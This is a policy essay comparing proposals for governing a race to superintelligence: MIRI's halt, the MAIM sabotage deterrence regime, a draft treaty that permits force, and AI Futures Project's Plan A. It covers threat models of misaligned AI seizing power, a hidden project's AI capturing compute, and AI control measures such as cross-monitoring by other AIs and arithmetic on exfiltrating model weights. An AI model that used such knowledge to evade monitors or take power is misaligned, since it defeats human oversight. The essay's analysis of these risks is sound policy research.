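MIRI rejects the assumption behind a national project, that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to use it. A better stealth bomber makes an air force stronger because the bomber has no goals of its own, but an advanced AI probably will have them. The United States could beat every other country to superintelligence and use it to dominate them for a while, but MIRI expects that the models would "immediately or eventually end up with the power".

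This argument keeps most of the unipolar assumption, in that there may well be a single winner, but the winner would be the AI rather than the project that built it. MIRI therefore wants to forbid every project, including an American one with excellent security and admirable aims.

The disagreement depends on how hard alignment is, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the United States has a 50% chance of finishing first if it doesn't race and 80% if it does, but haste lowers the chance that the winner can control its system from 90% to 80%. The aim of racing is a superintelligence that the United States controls, and racing raises the chance of that from 45% to 64%. If alignment is much harder, and haste lowers the chance of control from 10% to 5%, racing reduces the chance of achieving that aim from 5% to 4%.

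But if haste made no difference and the chance of control was 10% either way, racing would still raise America's chance of success from 5% to 8%. So pessimism about alignment justifies stopping one's own project only if there is also a way to stop the others. A halt with a 30% chance of lasting until somebody solved alignment would be much better than a race whose winner had a 10% chance of controlling its system, but much worse than one whose winner had an 80% chance. Aschenbrenner takes the risk of losing control seriously, but he prefers the race because he thinks the hope of a safety treaty is fanciful. Amodei is optimistic that alignment training, research into how models work, and other safeguards can deal with that risk.

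Barnett and Scher list seven kinds of failure, any of which would prevent a national project from achieving its goals. They include falling behind, war, misalignment and an authoritarian seizure of power. If the project had a 90% chance of avoiding each one, and the risks were independent, it would avoid all seven less than half the time. The risks aren't independent, though. For example, a bigger lead leaves more time for alignment but also gives a would-be dictator more power to seize.

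If a government insists on going ahead, Barnett and Scher suggest that it aim for a specific strategic capability and keep its AI as weak as that goal allows. Weaker AI would be less likely to take over. AI that merely replaced human workers could give a country a very large economic lead, which it might turn into lasting control. A decisive advantage may therefore not require superintelligence, in which case a country could still gain one under a ban on superintelligence alone.

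Hastings-Woodhouse takes a position between racing and halting. She agrees that stopping autocracies from dominating the world with AI should be a priority, but wants any centralised project to be able to give up the race. Before each new stage of development, its staff would have to show that continuing was safe. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, could refuse to let them train the next model. The project would also need a peaceful plan for using its advantage that preserved its adversaries' sovereignty and didn't provoke retaliation, which she concedes may be impossible.

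It is doubtful that such a project would stop. Barnett and Scher point out that centralisation could make a halt easier, because fewer developers would have to agree. But the people in charge might have to give up their power, and they would be deciding in a hurry. Developers who move quickly are likely to notice only the easier safety problems, and may conclude that there are no others.

### One winner or several?

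All these plans assume that one project could win outright. Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), considers what happens if several groups get self-improving AGI that follows their orders and none of them stops the rest. Sooner or later someone tells theirs to hide, build up its strength and take over, and whoever does this first probably wins. Decent people are likely to hesitate, so the winner may well be one of the worst.

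Herd thinks the world might survive for a while if only a handful of governments had AGI. If each owner has a 1% chance of attacking in any year, the chance of at least one attack with three owners is about 3% a year and 45% over twenty years. With thirty owners, it is 26% in the first year. So Herd most wants to prevent AGI from spreading to more owners.

A commenter on Herd's post saw a contradiction. If the first attacker probably wins, the first group with AGI should find it fairly easy to stop everyone else, so AGI would never have many owners. Herd replied that a successful attack can still be very bloody, so a responsible group might put it off until somebody less scrupulous acted. After the discussion, Herd came to hope that the first group would declare a moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits. This amounts to a pivotal act, and it would again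 leave the world with one power instead of several.

The answers to two questions, whether there will be one winner or several and whether the winner can align its system, go a long way towards determining which act is forbidden:

| | The winner can align its system | Nobody can align it in time |
|---|---|---|
| One winner | Aschenbrenner: a rival catching up, and after victory any unlicensed superintelligence | MIRI: every project, including one's own |
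| Several powers | Herd: the spread of self-improving AGI to more owners | The sabotage scenario in Barnett and Scher: any project that goes beyond what its rivals will tolerate |

The pivotal act doesn't fit neatly into one cell. It requires an aligned AGI, so it belongs in the top left with Aschenbrenner's plan, but Yudkowsky thinks present methods are not on course to produce such an AGI. The pivotal act therefore describes what a successful project would have to do, and anyone who expects every project to fail would naturally favor a halt.

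The lower right cell is the least settled. MIRI notes that countries might threaten to sabotage one another's projects either because they fear losing control of AI or because they want to prevent a rival from becoming dominant. The threat therefore doesn't show what they believe about alignment. Countries might also keep building dangerous AI for economic reasons after they had stopped racing for military advantage.

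If several powers could align their systems, they would have a calmer option than Herd's. In one ending that Barnett and Scher describe, based on a 2024 proposal called Chips for Peace, the United States and China monitor each other's projects and slowly raise the capabilities of their AI. An open rival project is acceptable under this arrangement, but a secret attempt to get ahead is forbidden. Barnett and Scher find it very unclear how this would end once both countries reached superintelligence.

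### Does one decision-maker have to be a tyrant?

A world with a single highest authority need not be a dictatorship, so the top row need not be a choice between dictatorship and extinction. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it effectively controls major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced.

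A singleton could contain many different people and groups pursuing their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. It might enforce only a few conditions and be almost invisible in daily life. One condition could be that nobody builds an unsafe superintelligence. Because nobody could challenge a singleton, it could also prevent arms races. If it were created early enough, it might even stop one state or company from using a technological breakthrough to take everything for itself.

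A singleton, or single decision-maker, could be benign, but the concept doesn't establish how likely that is. Bostrom warns that all of civilisation would depend on a bad singleton. When an ordinary state goes wrong, people can emigrate, neighbours can intervene, and reformers can learn from a more successful country. None of these remedies would exist under a bad singleton, and good enough surveillance could make it permanent. Bostrom adds that creating a singleton by force is especially risky when its opponents are still powerful, as they are in the middle of an AI race.

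How the decision-maker comes to power may therefore matter as much as what it forbids. MIRI accepts that a halt would also give fewer parties control over AI. It thinks the danger of permanent authoritarian rule would be relatively low if many countries had built the means of enforcement together, and more severe if a national project had already given one country a decisive advantage before the halt. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, neither the United States nor China would rule alone, though that might not reassure other countries much.

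## When does a bid for dominance or a first strike become the forbidden thing?

The multipolar assumption is that several powers survive the arrival of very capable AI and that each can seriously damage the others. They can then tolerate one another's AI projects even if they don't trust whoever is ahead, much as nuclear powers tolerate one another's missiles, but they can't tolerate an act that upsets the balance. A successful bid for dominance would upset it by leaving everyone else unable to hit back. A first strike, meaning a cyber or physical attack on a rival's AI project before it succeeds, could upset it by starting a war.

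Few proposals forbid first strikes outright, even among those that foresee several powers rather than a single winner. The best-known multipolar proposal relies on the threat of sabotage, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted permits military attacks as a last resort.

### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). States forbid one another any "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" and respond to one with sabotage. The ban doesn't depend on how hard alignment is, because the bidder's superintelligence would threaten every other country whether or not the bidder kept control of it.

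The clearest example of a bid for dominance is what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research and development entirely on its own (*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025). AI that only assists human researchers doesn't count, so this definition has the same loophole as a ban on recursive self-improvement. Rivals might see a recursion as a bid for dominance even if a private company ran it. Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power (*Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026).

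Sabotage can escalate in steps:

- Espionage: intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and where.
- Covert sabotage: hackers or insiders quietly spoil a training run, so that the model turns out worse than its developers expected.
- Open cyberattacks: the attacker disables a data centre's cooling or power supply.
- Physical strikes on data centres.

The next step after these is a wider war. Each step is meant to warn the rival that the next may follow, and to give both governments time to negotiate.

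Under MAD, a country retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before the rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The victim doesn't have to know who was responsible, because a government that expects its training runs to fail mysteriously has less reason to start them.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to keep sabotage from turning into war. Governments would explain which activities would provoke which response. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections, perhaps aided by AI, would replace some of the guesswork about a rival's progress. Governments would also avoid protecting their data centres too well, because a rival that couldn't get in by hacking might use missiles instead. This is in tension with the same strategy's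 nonproliferation rules, since a data centre that Chinese intelligence can enter may be open to criminals too.

In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

### Strikes that a treaty permits

Scher and colleagues need a way to stop governments that ignore sanctions, including those that never joined their treaty. Article XII of the draft therefore permits "Protective Actions", which may include hacking a project, seizing its chips or destroying its hardware by military force. A member may act only on credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. Except in an emergency, it must first try milder measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Its action must be proportionate, and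 it must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to annex territory or change the regime.

Members also agree not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions. In effect, each gives the others permission to attack it if it cheats. Countries outside the treaty give no such permission, but Article XII applies to them anyway, as it does to countries that withdraw. A withdrawing country has to give twelve months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

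The Executive Council reviews each action and may call for sanctions against a member whose attack was unnecessary or excessive. Its initial members, the United States and China, are also the countries best able to carry out such an attack, so one of them might end up reviewing its own. The draft also lets countries raise suspicions before anyone attacks. A country that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough to persuade the complaining country to wait, but they concede that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires.

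Article XII is based on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers pre-emption. The precedents for using force include Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These are no more reassuring, because neither Iran nor Iraq could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, as China or the United States could.

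Article XII has a clearer trigger for an attack than MAIM. The treaty sets numerical limits on training, and inspectors check them, so a government that wants to attack has to point to a breach. Under MAIM, governments judge for themselves when a rival is getting too strong, but both sides may keep improving their AI as long as neither tries to leap ahead.

### When would a government strike?

A simple inequality illustrates what might move a government from tolerating a rival's project to attacking it. Let *p* be the chance that an attack would stop the project in time, *L* the loss that stopping it would avert, *C* the direct cost of attacking, *q* the chance that the attack leads to a major war, and *E* the cost of that war. The government strikes when

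*pL* > *C* + *qE*.

The loss *L* depends on what the government believes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that subjugation by the rival would be a loss of 100, and that the government sees a chance *d* of this happening if it leaves the project alone. Then *L* = 100*d*. Suppose also that a major war would be a loss of 100, that attacking would itself bring a loss of 2, and that an attack has a 20% chance of escalating into a major war. The right-hand side is then 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 22.

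| What the government believes | *p* | *d* | Expected loss averted | Does it strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project probably won't bring dominance | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | No |
| The project probably will bring dominance | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30 | Yes |
| It probably will, but some data centres are hidden | 0.3 | 0.6 | 18 | No |
| Inspections show that the rival is far from superintelligence | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | No |

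Belief in a decisive advantage, whether or not it is true, makes the difference between the first two rows. Better spying may make an attack possible by showing a government where its rival's data centres are, but it can also remove the reason to attack if it shows that the rival has achieved little.

The speed of progress matters because a government can also wait. In the second row, attacking now brings a net gain of 8 compared with never attacking. Suppose that in six months the government would know for certain whether the project was dangerous. If progress is slow, an attack would still have a 50% chance of working then. There is a 60% chance that the danger turns out to be real, in which case the government attacks for a net gain of 50 − 22 = 28. Otherwise it leaves the project alone. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 28 = 16.8, about twice as much as attacking now.

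If progress is fast, an attack in six months might have only a 10% chance of working. The government wouldn't launch it, because it would avert an expected loss of 10 while causing a loss of 22. Waiting would therefore be worth nothing, and the government does better to attack now, on a 60% suspicion.

The inequality also shows why a government might escalate in steps. With these numbers, a physical strike makes sense once *d* is above 0.44. A cyberattack with only a 10% chance of stopping the project, a cost of 1 and a 2% risk of war would make sense once *d* was above 0.3, so a government whose fears grew slowly would start with the cyberattack.

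*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar condition for nuclear war. If a failed first strike always brings retaliation, the prize has to be worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of attacking. With *I* = 2 and *D* = 100, the prize must exceed 104 if π is 50%, and 920 if π is 10%. A country whose missiles are well hidden is therefore fairly safe. The paper argues that nothing similar restrains an AGI race, because the first country with an aligned AGI would dominate the others completely and they would have no way to retaliate.

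That conclusion depends on whether the winner can neutralise nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear arsenals even against superintelligence. But the paper adds that an unjustified fear of losing its deterrent could still make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

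They also give reasons to think governments are closer to the first row of the table than the second. Many policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

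Countries that are further behind in AI may be more dangerous. China can hope to catch up with the United States, but Russia has a weak AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. An understanding between the United States and China wouldn't remove that danger.

### Taking away the reason to attack

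Patell and Guest want the United States to reduce the fear that would motivate an attack. Under their strategy, which they call restraint, the United States would convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if it had AI that made doing so easy.

A promise alone would be hard to believe. Like the deal Aschenbrenner would offer China, it would have to bind a country that nobody could challenge any longer. That country's intentions could also change, because it might elect new leaders or its current ones might come to enjoy dominance. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States benefited.

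Patell and Guest therefore look for ways to deter aggression or even make it impossible. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how its AI behaves. It could also change the procedures for using powerful AI within the government, or the rules on who may start a war. More speculative measures depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Patell and Guest concede that these measures would probably not reassure an adversary that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it.

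Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that reassurance can work, and write that Russia would take no comfort from American promises to use superintelligence peacefully. This is probably true of promises alone. But restraint doesn't have to remove all fear to prevent a war. In the example above, reducing *d* from 0.6 to 0.4 would be enough, even though the adversary would still see a 40% chance of subjugation.

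*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr of the policy research organisation RAND, comes much closer to prohibiting first strikes. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to pre-empt each other's progress in AI. The United States could adopt this as official doctrine. No body would enforce the pledge, and Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem.

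Mazarr's plan is mostly about resilience. The United States would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure so that no single attack could disable it, and would keep the ability to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. In the inequality, resilience lowers *p*, the chance that an attack works. If that chance were only 20%, the government in the second row would lose 22 to avert an expected loss of 12, so it would not attack.

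Defending data centres is almost the opposite of MAIM's advice to leave them exposed. Good defences protect a bid for dominance as well as they protect a harmless project from a nervous rival. Building them could also be dangerous, because a rival that expects to lose its chance to attack may strike before they are finished, as it might if it faced very fast progress.

Mazarr can accept protected data centres because he doesn't expect a sudden leap to dominance. He thinks superintelligence will emerge through a thousand small steps, reach some fields long before others, and take years to produce practical advantages. He also says that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. If he is right, countries under MAIM would be threatening war to prevent something that is unlikely to happen. But a country that has promised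 not to strike may not discover that he is wrong until it is too late to change its mind.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

MAIM is both a prediction that states will sabotage one another's bids for dominance and a recommendation that they do so in an orderly way. In 2025 Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, criticised both. According to Mazarr's summary, one of their objections is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

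Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced training happens in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Both sides may be right for now, since spoiling one training run is much easier than destroying a country's AI industry. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects progress in hardware and algorithms to make any deterrence regime temporary. Once a dangerous system needs fewer chips, saboteurs will have to search many more places.

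Rehman and colleagues also doubt that a credible threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that carries on has to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research, and that its refusal to negotiate shows others that it is hostile and could justify harsher measures. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that sabotage alone may not deter a determined state. The state also has to fear the harsher measures that would follow, which are the steps most likely to lead to war.

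The critics' complaint about red lines is harder to answer. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, one of the treaty's drafters, says that deterrence requires a clearly communicated line and a credible commitment to respond when someone crosses it. He argues that an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals had time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years.

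They add that a line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is limited, because everyone notices a blackout, while a recursion could take place inside a data centre whose owner calls it ordinary research. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than MAIM's inventors acknowledge.

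Rehman and colleagues fear that this uncertainty would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia and might start a war over a misreading. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that misreadings are dangerous, but say the race to superintelligence creates that danger with or without MAIM. They would rather have states discuss their limits and escalate gradually than strike without warning. This is a good defence against critics who blame MAIM for all the instability, but it doesn't show that a standing threat to attack is safer than Mazarr's promise not to, particularly if progress is slow enough for governments to wait and learn more.

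Researchers still disagree about how suddenly one country could pull ahead. In their April 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think fully automated research could turn a small lead into a very large one. Present gaps between models can't settle this, because nobody has observed fully automated AI research.

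### How likely is it, and would it be good?

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later essay that takes the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja into account, breaks the prediction into three claims. Delaney is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and for simplicity assumes that the United States is ahead:

- China expects that it would lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (about 70% likely).
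- If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
- If both of these happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

The chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Even if each were 80% likely, the chance would be only about half. So someone can find every step of the argument plausible and still expect MAIM to fail.

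On the first claim, Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. On the second, China may believe that it can catch up quickly by stealing model weights, or fear that an attack would escalate. It seems unable to launch a long-range conventional missile strike that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear. On the third, the United States might think China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" and followed them with little action. The United States might also move its training into protected underground data centres. The main counterargument is that China could show it was serious by starting with small cyberattacks of a kind that states already treat as fairly normal.

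Delaney treats separately whether MAIM would be desirable, which depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help with alignment, and how one feels about sharing the future with China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slow joint path under MAIM has a 60% chance of solving alignment and an American race has a 30% chance. An American who values an American-led future at 100, a shared one at 80, and either nuclear war or failed alignment at zero would score MAIM at 0.6 × 80 = 48 and the race at 0.3 × 100 = 30. If the race carried no risk of nuclear war, MAIM would still be the better choice as long as its own risk was below 37.5%.

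If alignment were easy, with a 95% chance of success on the slow path and 90% in a race, MAIM would score 76 and the race 90. The same person would then prefer the race even if MAIM carried no risk of war. Someone pessimistic about alignment can therefore accept a dangerous standoff that an optimist would reject. But the standoff might itself make alignment harder. *Against racing to AGI* points out that states would want AI that strongly favoured their side and helped police their rivals, and that this might encourage the power-seeking tendencies that people hoped to prevent with the extra time.

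These preferences lead to opposite advice about construction and security. On Delaney's account, someone who prefers MAIM to an American race would build data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Someone who prefers the race would harden the data centres in advance, try to reassure China, and commit the United States to severe retaliation if China attacked anyway.

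## Why do two plans that share a fear of misaligned AI forbid different things?

A joint slowdown could spare the United States and China the choice between a race and a standoff. Two groups that fear AI will escape human control have worked out detailed plans for one. Scher and colleagues would halt the development of more capable general AI. Plan A, by AI Futures Project, would let companies keep developing it under a ceiling that the American and Chinese governments raise together. The danger an author fears therefore does not alone determine what the author forbids. Both plans require governments to track the world's AI chips, but they set different rules for how anyone may use them.

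Plan A came out in July 2026 as a year-by-year story with more than a dozen supplements. According to *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan's writers individually give it a 3–15% chance of coming true. They call it the least bad plan they know of.

### What Plan A permits

In the scenario, the two governments stop all large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029, and training then resumes under joint rules. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario but speaks only for himself, describes most of these rules in *Introducing Plan A*:

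- Chips: the few companies that design and make AI chips may sell only to licensed buyers, and inspectors from both countries watch the factories. Investigators trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use.
- Data centres: nearly all chips go to licensed sites that the other country's auditors can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.
- Capability: companies train better models, but only up to a ceiling that rises at the same rate in both countries. Runaway intelligence explosions are illegal.
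- Pause: in the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising at about the level of the most brilliant people, and AI at that level works on alignment.
- Growth: AI-driven industry may expand only in special zones that all parties monitor, and governments limit the production of robots. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years, which could start another arms race.

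In Plan A, people give AI the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons around 2040, once they are confident that it is aligned. Human governments still make ordinary policy. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, would prefer a slower handover, and *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* notes that the authors would too.

Plan A also requires "total research transparency", which *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes. Frontier companies do their research in special data centres, and almost all their code, algorithms and experimental records are open to the public. Anyone can rent computing power there and run the same experiments as the companies' staff. Model weights and some training data stay secret. Ordinary customers use approved models that run in separate data centres.

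| | Scher and colleagues' treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training more capable general AI | Forbidden above a fixed amount of compute | Allowed up to a rising ceiling, then paused near top-human level |
| AI that can automate AI research | Development stops before anyone builds it | Allowed in monitored data centres, but not in a runaway explosion |
| Building more AI chips | Allowed if large clusters are monitored | Encouraged, in monitored data centres |
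| Research into better algorithms | Restricted, and partly prohibited | Public, but slowed by regulators |
| Industrial automation | Allowed with narrow AI | Allowed with general AI, within limits on growth and robots |
| Superintelligence | Forbidden until it can be built safely | Forbidden until around 2040, or later if alignment takes longer |
| Response to a serious breach | Sanctions, then force as a last resort | Threats and bargaining, then destruction of data centres |

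### Why keep making AI more capable?

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, argues that the length of a slowdown is a poor measure of its value. Solving alignment well enough might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed, but many capable AIs could do that research in much less time. Research on weak systems might also be wasted. If the world had paused to study safety before anyone invented the transformer, researchers would have had to discard most of their results.

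A deal also lets companies accept what the co-author calls a safety tax, the extra compute that a safer method needs. Today's models often write out their reasoning in words, which people can monitor. A model that reasoned in numbers nobody could read might be more efficient, so a company in a race has an incentive to develop one. Under Plan A, both countries could ban this kind of reasoning and use more chips to get the same performance.

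The co-author gives the following chances of a great future:

- 95% with ten years of Plan A, done well.
- 50% with ten years of strict compute limits and no exceptions for safety research.
- 20% with no slowdown.

The 95% applies only if the plan goes right. If half of all attempts failed and left the world no better off than without a slowdown, the overall chance would be about 58%. The 50% is for a cruder policy than the treaty, which lets its technical body authorise special training runs for safety research.

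Plan A would get most of its AI progress from extra chips because inspectors can count and guard chips, whereas researchers can take ideas with them when they leave a laboratory. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into algorithms. Plan A would instead make new algorithms less profitable by letting competitors copy them at once, which gives companies less reason to race for them. It would also have regulators slow algorithmic progress directly. A commenter on the launch post reports that Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, has conceded that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation (AI Futures Project).

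Publication weakens companies' incentive to fund safety research too, because they can't keep the benefits to themselves. The co-author therefore proposes large public subsidies for alignment.

### How long can a deal last?

AI Futures Project calls a near-total shutdown Plan S. Plan S would ban AI research that needs a lot of compute, and the transparency plan compares it to MIRI's proposal. One clear advantage for negotiators is that inspectors would only need to check that nobody was using the declared chips for training, so neither country would have to show the other its algorithms.

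Plan A takes this option seriously, and one of its authors wrote that it "might even be better than Plan A". Plan A does not recommend it, mainly because it expects the deal to break down eventually. A world that had stopped AI research would then go back to racing without having learned much from more capable systems. If Plan A broke down after eight years, companies would at least have had AI doing alignment research for several years.

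*Five counterintuitive insights* cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or degrading significantly within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the deal would have a 25% chance of surviving for twenty years and a 12.5% chance of surviving for thirty, so a halt that needs decades would probably fail. But the risk might fall once both countries were used to the inspections. If it fell to 2% a year after the first decade, the deal would have about a 33% chance of surviving for thirty years.

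Past nuclear agreements suggest that a halt could collapse quickly or last for decades. Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, while the START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades before they lapsed in 2026. A halt that lasted as long as START might be long enough for Scher and colleagues.

Alexander gives other reasons to hurry. Dangerous systems get cheaper to train, and eventually no inspector could verify a deal. AI might also help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so a long delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. He thinks this last reason still allows decades of delay, but not centuries.

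Both plans need China to agree. Alexander expects China to welcome an enforced tie because it is behind. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions this, since China leads in many industries and may not believe that an AI gap of about eight months threatens it. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

### What could a hidden project do?

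Plan A assumes that both countries will cheat if they can. Alexander reports its estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. A government might secretly train military AI on the other 1.5%, but by Plan A's calculation it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that a competent Chinese project could divert less, about 0.5% of the world's compute. In the launch discussion, one author assumes hidden chips equivalent to roughly 500,000 H100s. The world would have the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, half of them doing AI research.

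A rough calculation shows what the ten-year estimate depends on. The hidden project has 1/200 of the compute used for legal research. Suppose that building a dangerous system takes as much compute as all legal research uses in a year. With the methods of 2029, the hidden project would need 200 years. If the compute required fell threefold each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, it would fall 200-fold in

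ln 200 / ln 3 ≈ 4.8 years,

and the project could then build the system in one more year. To keep the 200-fold fall from happening within a decade, governments would have to hold the yearly improvement to about 1.7-fold. If the project had 1.5% of the world's chips, or three million, they would have to hold it to about 1.4-fold.

So finding the last few chips helps, but slowing algorithmic progress helps more. Total research transparency makes the second task harder, because a hidden project can read what everyone else publishes. The co-author estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress and 10% of progress in model weights would leak to it. Since algorithms and training compute each account for about half of all progress, the project would get

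0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 38%

of the total. If researchers and auditors worked in sealed sites and could send almost nothing out, the figure would be only 7%. Plan A's authors accept the larger leak because they think bad regulation is a greater danger than a hidden project, and that public scrutiny makes regulation better. The co-author still sees a chance of around 20% that a hidden project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the others to respond.

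A hidden project could be more dangerous under Plan S. One author imagines a world in 2040 where AI development has stopped and negotiations over restarting it have stalled. Someone with 100,000 hidden chips has kept improving the algorithms and is a few years from automating AI research. The same project would matter much less under Plan A, because everyone else would have very capable AI too.

A commenter who prefers a shutdown disagrees. AI chips may wear out after about five years, and a hidden project that couldn't buy replacements would shrink. The commenter also puts the chance that spies would find it at over 70%. Under a shutdown, even a successful project's AI would have few robots or large data centres to take over, whereas under Plan A a secretly built superior AI could try to seize some of the enormous legal supply. The objection is reasonable because a hidden project's danger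 depends partly on what its AI could capture afterwards.

### Can confined AI solve alignment?

Thomas Larsen, one of Plan A's authors, says the plan is to get AI to the level of top human experts quickly and pause only then. The treaty would stop development before AI reaches that level.

Plan A doesn't assume that its AI researchers are aligned, so it relies on AI control to get useful work from them safely. The AI works in guarded data centres, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything it does and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers train misaligned models to test the defences. Guards search people for storage devices when they enter or leave. Alexander concedes that none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan caps AI at human level.

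These precautions are much stricter than OpenAI's were before the attack on Hugging Face, so that incident doesn't show that Plan A's would fail. But some of the details need work. Alexander says stealing a model's weights over the network would take decades, but the transparency plan would cap outgoing data at about one megabyte per second, and at that speed the 1,400 gigabytes of a model like Kimi K3 would take only 16 days. For the theft to take twenty years, defenders would have to keep a thief from using more than about 0.2% of the traffic. The cap alone isn't enough, though future models will probably be larger and the public record of all outgoing data would make smuggling harder.

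Confining the AI also doesn't show whether its research is correct. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects people working with AI on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he doubts people would listen to it.

Plan A has a partial answer, because outside researchers could examine the evidence and repeat the experiments. They would be more likely to catch a mistake than a few employees whose company wanted to continue. But more reviewers won't help much if nobody can tell a good solution from a convincing bad one.

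### Would more chips make a later explosion faster?

If a deal collapsed after years of building data centres, companies could resume racing with far more compute than they had before. Plan A calls this extra compute "dry tinder". *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* names Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report on coups, among those who worry about it. *Five counterintuitive insights* agrees that it could leave the world worse off than no slowdown would have.

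The proposed remedy is mutually assured compute destruction. After the deal, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its sites against the other, which would be next door. If China tried to seize the American sites, the Americans would destroy the chips as they left, and China would do the same in Canada. Each country would keep an agreed smaller stock of chips, in proportion to its compute before the deal. The idea resembles MAIM, but ideally the owners would destroy their own chips, without any bombing.

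The destruction of chips would have to be extremely thorough. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that Plan A allows chips equivalent to up to 100 billion H100s to run models for users. If 0.2% of those survived, they would provide as much compute as the whole world had at the start of 2029.

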